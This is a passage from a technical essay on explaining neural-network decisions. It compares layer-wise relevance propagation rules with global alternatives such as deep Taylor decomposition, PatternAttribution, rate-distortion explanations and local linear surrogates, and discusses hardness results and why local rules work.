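The first network added up the activations of a single layer of 400 ReLU neurons. Every method put most of the relevance on the right digit, but the nearest-root heatmaps marked only parts of it and left out a large fraction of the score. The w-squared rule gave similar but blurrier heatmaps. The z-B rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they covered the whole digit.

Much of this loss was unavoidable. Where a sum of ReLUs reaches zero, every neuron is off and the gradient is zero, so the expansion would assign nothing to the input. The search therefore needs to stop earlier, and Montavon and colleagues took the nearest point where the output was below 10% of its original value. A sum of ReLUs is convex, so its slope never decreases along a straight line from that point to the input, and the slope at the reference point underestimates the rise. For example, f(x) =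 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) equals 5 at x = 3 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, where its slope is 1. The expansion assigns 1·2.5 = 2.5 to the input, half of the score.

The second network had two such layers. The global expansion now produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps, while deep Taylor decomposition produced complete ones, much like those for the shallow network. This was true whether deep Taylor decomposition assumed a constant factor in the relevance or learned a model of the relevance from data. The heatmaps from these two versions looked about equally good, though the constant-factor version conserved all the relevance and the learned version nearly all of it.

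This comparison is weak evidence because it used only two small networks trained on one artificial task. Montavon and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and measured only conservation and positivity, which the local rules guarantee by construction. They didn't remove pixels to see whether the score fell. Finding the nearest root is only one possible global objective, so its failure here is not evidence against the others.

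### Fitting each neuron's rule to data

A less ambitious approach keeps the backward pass and optimises the rule at each neuron. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) starts from a linear model with two inputs, x1 = y + e and x2 = e, where y is the quantity to predict and e is an unrelated disturbance, which the paper calls a distractor. The model computes x1 − x2, which cancels the distractor. With y = 1 and e = 10, the input is (11, 10) and LRP-0 assigns relevances of (11, −10), although x2 contains no information about y.

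Their method, PatternAttribution, splits a neuron's input x into a signal S(x) and a distractor x − S(x). A good split leaves nothing in the distractor that would help to predict the neuron's output y:

quality = 1 − max over v of corr(y, v·(x − S(x)))

If the signal is proportional to the output, the best split has a simple formula, which gives the propagation rule

share of the neuron's relevance that goes to j = w_j · cov(x_j, y) / var(y)

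In the example, x2 doesn't covary with y, so the method assigns (1, 0). For ReLU neurons, Kindermans and colleagues fit the active and inactive cases separately. Fitting the rules for VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each explanation takes one backward pass, as in LRP.

A perturbation test on VGG-16 measured how quickly the probability of the predicted class fell as patches of 9 × 9 pixels were replaced with their average colour. It fell fastest for the version with separate active and inactive cases, by a large margin over LRP-0. The simpler version, with one fit per neuron, did worse than both LRP-0 and the w-squared rule, even though it had scored much better than the w-squared rule on the per-neuron objective. Improving every step therefore did not reliably improve the finished heatmap. The test did not include a composite, which would have been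 a stronger baseline than LRP-0.

The objective doesn't determine the rule by itself either. LRP-0 treats the whole input as signal, so its distractor is zero and can't predict the output. Only the assumption that the signal is proportional to the output excludes this solution. Whether (1, 0) is the better answer also depends on what one wants to know. Setting x2 to zero raises the model's output from 1 to 11, so the model uses x2, and someone studying the model's behaviour would want the explanation to show that.

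PatternAttribution is still greedy, because it fits each neuron without considering the neurons above it. In the cancelling network, the output h1 − h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1) equals x2. If x1 and x2 vary independently and equally widely, only h1 covaries with the output, so h1 correctly gets all the relevance. But h1 covaries equally with both inputs, so x1 gets half of the relevance even though it doesn't affect the output. If x1 varies ten times as widely as x2, x1 gets 99%. PatternAttribution was also among the methods that lost almost all information about the chosen output in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

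### Searching for the best settings

Another approach is to score finished heatmaps and keep the rules that produce the best scores. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues did this for LRP-gamma on VGG-13, a 13-layer relative of VGG-16, in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022). They divided the layers into four groups and tried six values of γ, from 0 to 10, in each group. They ran all 1,296 combinations on two versions of the network, for a total of 2,592 settings.

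The two versions compute the same function. The original contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by fixed amounts after training. In the other version, Pahde and colleagues merged these layers into the neighbouring ones, a step they call canonisation. This can greatly change an LRP heatmap, because most LRP rules are not implementation-invariant. In a separate test on DenseNet-121, merging raised the perturbation score of z-plus from 0.15 to 0.31. On EfficientNet-B0, it lowered the score of a composite with α = 2 from 0.29 to 0.20.

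No setting was best on every measure. A heatmap's stability under small changes to the image depended mainly on γ in the lowest layers, and its class sensitivity mainly on γ in the dense layers at the top. A large γ near the input improved faithfulness, helped mark the right object and concentrated the relevance on fewer pixels. These results fit the composites that practitioners had already found by eye.

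The scores are a weak guide when a search can exploit them. The first-pixel heatmap is as concentrated as possible, and the even heatmap hardly changes when the image does. Restricting the search to LRP rules excludes such extremes, but the highest score may still result from a quirk in the measure.

A single setting for all images can also work on one input and fail on another. On the cancelling network at (10, 1), LRP-gamma with γ = 0.1 ranks x2 first, so it gets the maximum score in a perturbation test. At (100, 1), the same γ ranks x1 first, assigning 0.90 to x1 and 0.10 to x2.

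In *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) replaced the grid with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly samples settings and moves towards those that score well. They tuned a separate value for every layer of VGG-16 on 64 ImageNet photographs, then evaluated the results with the same three measures they had optimised.

| Version | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) |
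|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| LRP-epsilon, tuned | 0.058 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The faithfulness figures that put the tuned alpha-beta rule far ahead of LRP-0 are hard to trust. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1. Tuned LRP-epsilon also scores below LRP-0, although the two are nearly equal when ε is small, so a search that allowed small values should have done about as well as LRP-0. LRP-0 is also the only untuned version of LRP in the comparison, so the alpha-beta rule's gain over it may come mostly from the rule itself rather than from tuning it. Including a standard composite would have been the natural way to find out.

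### The smallest set of features that keeps the output

Rate-distortion explanations give up the backward pass and start from an explicit definition of relevance. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, call a set of features relevant if the output barely changes when one keeps those features and fills in the rest at random. For a set S, the expected change is the distortion:

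D(S) = E[½·(f(x) − f(y))²]

where y equals the input x on S and is random elsewhere. The best explanation is the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. On the cancelling network at (10, 1), with random values that are never negative, this set is x2 alone. Keeping x2 fixes the output at 1 whatever happens to x1.

The definition treats redundant evidence differently from LRP. If a classifier can recognise a bird equally well by its beak or its feet, the smallest set contains only one of them, and the other gets no credit even though it would have been enough by itself.

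Searching through all sets is impossible for an image, so Macdonald and colleagues give every feature a score s_i between 0 and 1. A score of 1 keeps the feature and a score of 0 replaces it completely. They then use gradient descent to minimise

D(s) + λ·Σ_i s_i

where a larger λ favours smaller explanations. Every image needs its own search, while LRP needs one backward pass.

Each step of the search also needs an estimate of the distortion. To avoid running the network on many random inputs, Macdonald and colleagues pass the mean and variance of the activations forwards through the layers, treating each layer's input as normally distributed. Their simplest version also treats the neurons within a layer as uncorrelated. Although the objective is global, evaluating it layer by layer in this way can bring back the cancellation error. If x1 is random in the cancelling network, h1 and h2 rise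 and fall together and their difference stays constant. Ignoring their correlation means adding their variances, which wrongly makes x1 appear to matter. A second version keeps an approximation of the correlations and would get this case right.

Macdonald and colleagues compared their method with LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and five others. They started from random images, restored the original pixels in order of relevance and measured how fast the distortion fell. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell fastest with their method. On photographs from STL-10, their method was best when only a few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better once more had been restored.

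This is the clearest case of a global objective outperforming LRP, but the test measures almost exactly what the method minimises, which LRP isn't designed to minimise. The averages also cover only 50 images per collection. The later *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to any differentiable model and applies it to audio and to simulations of cities.

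### Simple models with an error bound

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) search for a small linear model that stands in for the original one near a given input. Features are yes-or-no properties, coded as 1 and −1. The linear model may use at most k of them, and its output must equal the original model's output at that input. This second condition is the same as conservation, because the terms of the linear model must add up to the output.

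In their example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. The explanation has two terms, −3 percentage points for the applicant's low debt and +11 for a short credit history. It shows the direction and size of each effect, which a set of relevant features would not.

Ideally, the explanation would minimise the *relevance error*, which is how far the original output tends to change among inputs that the linear model can't distinguish from x. Finding this minimum is intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, the average squared gap between the two models on random inputs near x, and prove that

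relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

The parameter σ sets how close the random inputs stay to x. A random input agrees with x on all k chosen features with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. The average error over the inputs that agree can't exceed the overall average error divided by this probability, which gives the factor (1 + e^(−σ))^k. With k = 5, the factor is 32 for σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, but only about 1.9 for σ = 2, where each feature has a 12% chance of changing.

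An exact solver finds a provably optimal fit to the sampled inputs within seconds on small and medium problems, and a faster approximate one handles the largest. Both solvers had lower relevance error than LIME and MAPLE, two established methods that also fit simple local models. The comparison did not include LRP. The guarantee applies to a handful of yes-or-no features, so to use the method on a photograph, someone would first have to divide the picture into parts that are either present or absent.

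### Why the global problem is hard

Explanations that aren't linear can be intractable too. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), by Stephan Wäldchen and three colleagues, who also developed the rate-distortion method, proves that finding a small relevant set for inputs made of zeros and ones is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder than NP. The problem is hard because there are many possible sets to search, and checking even one of them exactly means counting how many ways of filling in the other inputs keep the output the same.

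Finding even a fairly small set is hard. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping every feature already guarantees a factor of d. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, d^(1−α) is about 4,000.

The proof builds a classifier from a standard NP-hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true. The classifier outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every switch in a long separate list is on. In the input to explain, all the formula's variables and all the switches are on. If some assignment of values makes the formula true, fixing a fairly small set of features is enough to keep the output at 1 almost always. If no assignment does, only the switches can produce a 1, and one has to fix nearly all of them. The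 list can be made so long that even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would show whether the formula can ever be true.

These are worst-case results about networks built to be difficult, and trained image classifiers may be easier. For simpler models such as decision trees, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) gives efficient algorithms for finding relevant sets that stop being relevant if any single feature is removed, although smaller relevant sets may exist. The hardness results are a good reason to use heuristics, but they don't favour LRP over gradient descent on the distortion.

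Approximately checking a set of features is also much easier than searching for one. We can keep the features in the set, fill in the rest at random many times, and count how often the output stays the same. We can therefore test the top pixels of an LRP heatmap against the global objective even when we can't optimise it.

### Do the impossibility theorems cover LRP?

Optimisation wouldn't help if attributions couldn't answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the same axiom as before. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

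Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for moderately rich classes of models, without strong assumptions about the training algorithm or the data, we can't conclude that people who use such attributions do better than random guessing at inferring how a model would behave on changed inputs. The same is true of using attributions to detect spurious features or to advise people on what to change to get a different decision.

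Two functions of a single input illustrate the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x)
g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1)

Both f and g are 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of zero every complete method assigns 2 to x for both functions. But at x = 2, raising x raises f and lowers g.

The theorem's conditions don't fit LRP well. The z-plus rule and LRP-gamma are not linear. For ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) at (2, 1), z-plus assigns 1 to x1, but it assigns 2 for ReLU(x1) alone. LRP-0 is linear in ReLU networks, but it is complete only if they have no biases. In such networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so a function of one input can bend only at zero. This class of models is probably not rich enough for the theorem.

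A rule that the theorem doesn't cover can still have the problem. At x = 2, z-plus assigns 2 to x for both f and g, just as a complete method would. LRP-0 assigns 2 for f and −2 for g. These signs match the direction of each effect, but for g the remaining 4 goes to the bias.

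## Why do purely local rules work as well as they do?

The z-plus rule can assign relevance to the wrong input even in a network with only two hidden neurons, and each additional layer can add another error. Yet on trained image classifiers, several LRP variants outperform gradient × input in the blurring test by Binder and colleagues, although gradient × input has no local errors to accumulate. At least four explanations are plausible. They make different predictions, but much of the existing evidence fits more than one of them.

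### Damping noisy gradients

The exact gradient of a deep network can be too noisy to be a useful summary. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied networks that turn one number into another through hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons each, with random, untrained weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient varied like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

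In a network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is provably 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random, two gradients are correlated only through the paths they share. The proof assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs, so each layer halves the proportion of shared paths. After 16 layers, the correlation is about 0.000015.

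Rules that favour positive contributions reduce this noise. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 10 and −9 from two inputs. LRP-0 passes on 10 and −9. LRP-gamma with γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution to 20, then divides both contributions by their sum, 11, so it passes on about 1.82 and −0.82. The z-plus rule passes on 1 and 0. An error of 0.1 in the neuron's relevance therefore changes the first input's share by 1 under LRP-0, 0.18 under LRP-gamma and 0.1 under z-plus.

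The rules also behave differently when the neuron's activation is close to zero. In the table, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the neuron's activation, so under LRP-0 the neuron's relevance equals its activation. The other two rules start from the same relevance.

| Contributions | Relevance | LRP-0 | LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 10 and −9 | 1.82 and −0.82 | 1 and 0 |
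| 10 and −9.9 | 0.1 | 10 and −9.9 | 0.20 and −0.10 | 0.1 and 0 |
| 10 and −10.1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Under LRP-0, a tiny change in the input can make two shares of about 10 and −10 disappear at once. Under the other two rules, the shares are already close to zero when the neuron switches off.

Samek and colleagues describe LRP-gamma as a smoothed chain rule. If a neuron's relevance is its activation times a coefficient c, the coefficients follow

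c_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) · [a_k / Σ_i a_i·(w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺)] · c_k

At γ = 0 the bracket is 1 for every active neuron, so the rule reduces to ordinary backpropagation. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9, γ = 1 lowers the bracket to 1/11. Samek and colleagues compare the effect to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, but LRP-gamma needs only one backward pass. LRP-gamma also biases the explanation towards positive values. Z-plus drops the −9 completely, even though it is almost as large in magnitude as the 10. Increasing γ therefore improves the explanation only as long as the reduction in noise outweighs the increase in bias.

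LRP-0's noisy heatmaps on VGG-16 and its better performance on the shallower CaffeNet support this account. But the theorem covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the noise.

Residual networks provide another check because, with batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as about 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds to its input. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1. Gradients should therefore be less noisy on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, and LRP should improve on them less.

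Samek and colleagues found that LRP performed better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 in a pixel-flipping test, but they attribute this to VGG-16's pooling layers, which suit relevance propagation better than ResNet-50's strided convolutions. Their heatmap file sizes don't show the expected drop in noise. Integrated gradients heatmaps averaged 5,795 bytes on VGG-16 and 5,978 on ResNet-50, while LRP heatmaps averaged 1,828 and 2,928. However, file size is a crude measure of noise, and integrated gradients already averages several gradients.

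A more direct test would be to average gradient × input over many noisy copies of each image. If damping is the main reason for LRP's success, the averaged version should perform about as well as LRP on the same network.

### Simple subproblems left by training

Montavon and colleagues suggest that training splits the network's function into simpler functions, each mapping one layer to the next. The first layer's neurons might each respond to a pattern in one small part of the image, and later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. If each layer has a simple job, a local rule should lose little when it divides relevance across that layer.

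Montavon and colleagues don't measure how simple the layers are, but their heatmaps offer some indirect support for the idea that the layers are simple. CaffeNet and GoogleNet have different architectures, yet their heatmaps for the same photographs looked very similar. GoogleNet, the more accurate of the two, also put more relevance on the important parts of the picture. However, the researchers judged this by eye on a small number of photographs. Two networks that respond to the same visible features could also have similar heatmaps even if neither had simple layers.

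Training doesn't always produce the simplest division of a task among layers. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small linear networks to copy their input, with random noise added to the target. Each layer adds a learned correction to what it receives, so the simplest solution sets every correction to zero. But in a two-layer network, the first layer can transform the input in any reversible way and the second can undo it, with the same expected error.

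Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which estimates the gradient from small random batches, consistently favoured particular solutions. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the first layer came close to a rotation or reflection, and the second reversed it. When the noise was uneven, the layers also stretched and shrank the input. For example, the formula for this effect predicts that a direction with a sixteenth of the average noise variance shrinks to half its size in the first layer and doubles in the second. With uneven noise, even a penalty on large weights did not bring the network fully to the simplest solution.

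Arditi and colleagues did not test LRP, but a rotation by 45 degrees shows why the choice of solution matters. We can leave out a scale factor that doesn't affect the shares:

h1 = x1 − x2
h2 = x1 + x2
output = (h1 + h2)/2 = x1

For the input (3, 1), the hidden values h1 and h2 are 2 and 4, and the output is 3. The z-plus rule gives h1 a relevance of 1 and h2 a relevance of 2. All of h1's relevance goes to x1, and h2's splits into 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so the totals are (2.5, 0.5). If both layers copied their input, z-plus would give the correct (3, 0). LRP-0 gives (3, 0) for both networks.

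This result refutes a general claim that training produces the simplest possible layers, but it is weak evidence about image classifiers. The networks were linear, and most had only 16 inputs. When Arditi and colleagues wrote each correction as a product of two matrices, training did shrink the corrections to zero. The same happened with small blocks containing ReLUs, which are closer to the blocks in a real residual network.

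One could test the account on classifiers by training networks with nearly the same outputs but different internal decompositions, then running z-plus on the same images. The heatmaps should get worse as the decompositions become more complicated. Pahde and colleagues made a similar comparison by merging batch normalisation layers, which greatly changed how well z-plus did on DenseNet-121, but they changed the layers by hand after training.

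### Help from the forward pass

LRP-0, LRP-epsilon, LRP-gamma and z-plus all multiply by activations, so they send relevance only to neurons that responded to the image. If a network has neurons that detect fur, those neurons are active where there is fur, so even a crude division of relevance among active neurons is likely to reach the animal. This is how z-plus could find the right object on the CLEVR questions without taking the answer into account.

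Convolutional layers also keep relevance near its source, because each neuron is connected to only a small patch of the layer below. Over many layers, these patches add up to a large area. A neuron in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is indirectly connected to a square of 196 × 196 pixels in the 224 × 224 image. But far more paths lead to the middle of that square than to its edges. If every layer divided relevance evenly, the neuron's relevance would spread around the centre with a standard deviation of only about 26 pixels in each direction.

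The heatmaps in Montavon and colleagues' paper are consistent with this account. They marked both frogs in a picture of two and gave little relevance to the grass behind a motorcycle. They did less well on sheep in front of a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. We would expect this if relevance follows local activations, since similar textures activate similar neurons. However, the network may also have used the background, in which case the heatmaps were right.

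Samek and colleagues give an example of the difference between finding objects and telling classes apart. In a picture of a locomotive pulling a passenger car, both vehicles received positive relevance for the raw "passenger car" score. When they instead explained the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "passenger car" to the probability of all other classes, the locomotive's relevance became negative. They had changed only the calculation at the top of the network, so the image and the activations were the same both times.

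Activations show where the objects are but not which object a score depends on. This fits Kohlbrenner and colleagues' results on photographs with several classes, where using z-plus in every layer did much worse than a composite of rules. Locality in convolutions also can't explain LRP's good results on transformers, because attention can move information between any two tokens. Residual connections may have a similar effect there, since they give relevance a direct route back to the same token.

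A simple way to measure how much the activations contribute would be to leave out the learned weights and divide relevance by activation alone:

share of neuron k's relevance that goes to neuron j = a_j / Σ_i a_i

where the sum runs over the neurons that feed k. If this rule did as well as z-plus, the forward pass and the network's connections would account for most of z-plus's success.

### Tests that forgive wrong amounts

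Pixel-flipping can't detect an error that leaves the order of the features unchanged. Tests that remove regions of 9 × 9 pixels are even less sensitive to errors because they average over 81 pixels. If the pixels' errors are independent and equally large, averaging reduces the error to a ninth. A systematic error, such as leaving out all negative relevance, doesn't shrink this way, so region tests mask the noise of LRP-0 better than the bias of z-plus. Tests that measure how much positive relevance falls inside a box do the opposite, because leaving out negative relevance doesn't lower a method's score.

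A good score can also reflect a weakness of the network. In Samek and colleagues' pixel-flipping test, which filled in removed pixels from their surroundings, integrated gradients lowered the class score fastest at first but then levelled off. One picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog lost most of its score after 10% of its pixels were removed, yet looked almost unchanged. Samek and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, and that removing them had in effect created an adversarial example. LRP lowered the score more steadily, until no evidence for the class was left. The ranking of the methods can therefore depend on whether one compares the start of the curve or all of it.

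A method with large local errors may score well because the test is insensitive to those errors. But that wouldn't explain why LRP scores higher than gradient × input on the same test, unless the test is less sensitive to LRP's errors than to those of gradient × input.

The choice of rule matters more when amounts and signs count, as it did on the Lorenz system. But when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed an input from one of their models, they found that the amounts can contain real information, at least with signs ignored. To test whether LRP owes its success to lenient tests, one could remove single regions from an image and compare each change in the classifier's score with the region's relevance. If it does, its lead should disappear when the amounts count.

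### Which explanations can hold together

The damping explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that training produces simple subproblems, if "simple" means that few contributions cancel. The z-plus and LRP-0 rules are identical when no contributions are negative, so with little cancellation their heatmaps would be nearly identical and there would be little noise to damp. On VGG-16 the two rules produce very different heatmaps, which is evidence of a lot of cancellation. A weaker claim, that training produces neurons that respond to recognisable parts of objects, is compatible with damping. The explanation based on activations depends on this weaker claim, because activations can guide relevance to an animal only if some neurons respond to animals.

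In the lower layers of a composite, damping limits the noise and the activations keep relevance in place. The explanation that the tests are forgiving is compatible with all the others.

| Explanation | Rule it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | LRP-gamma with a moderate γ | It reduces noise but keeps some negative relevance |
| Simple subproblems | z-plus | It loses little if few contributions cancel |
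| Activations and locality | z-plus or the flat rule in the lower layers | A crude division is enough once relevance is near the object |
| Forgiving tests | Depends on the test | Region tests hide noise, and box tests hide missing signs |

### How far local errors can add up

The papers that derive LRP's rules don't bound the error of the final heatmap. The conservation results of Montavon and colleagues concern only the total relevance, which can be correct even if the relevance is assigned to the wrong pixels.

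For z-plus, it is easy to derive a bound. The shares are never negative and add up to at most one, so passing an error down can't increase its size, measured as the sum of absolute values. If we choose some reference as the correct division at each layer, it follows that

final error ≤ e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n

where e_l is the error that step l would make if it received the correct relevance.

On the cancelling network at (10, 1), this bound is too loose to be useful. With LRP-0 as the reference, the correct relevances of the hidden neurons are 11 and −10, but z-plus assigns 1 and 0, an error of 20. The next step adds no error because all its weights are positive. The bound is therefore 20, but two non-negative attributions of a score of 1 cannot differ by more than 2. The actual error, between (0.91, 0.09) and (0, 1), is 1.82.

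The error shrinks from 20 to 1.82 because z-plus gives h1 10 units too little and h2 10 units too much, and both neurons pass most of their relevance to x1, where the two errors nearly cancel. In a deep network, the mixing that erases class information under z-plus also erases such errors. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, as in the earlier two-neuron example, the effect of misplaced relevance shrinks by a factor of five at each layer. A greedy method can't revise its early choices, but under z-plus those choices have little influence on the final pattern.

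LRP-0 does not prevent errors in relevance from growing as they pass down the network. At a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9, an error of 0.1 in the relevance becomes errors of magnitude 1 and 0.9 one layer down, which together are 19 times the original. With LRP-gamma at γ = 1, the factor is about 2.6.

A tighter error bound would have to account for this mixing. It would still apply only to the chosen reference, because LRP-0, the nearest root and Shapley values can each define a different correct division.
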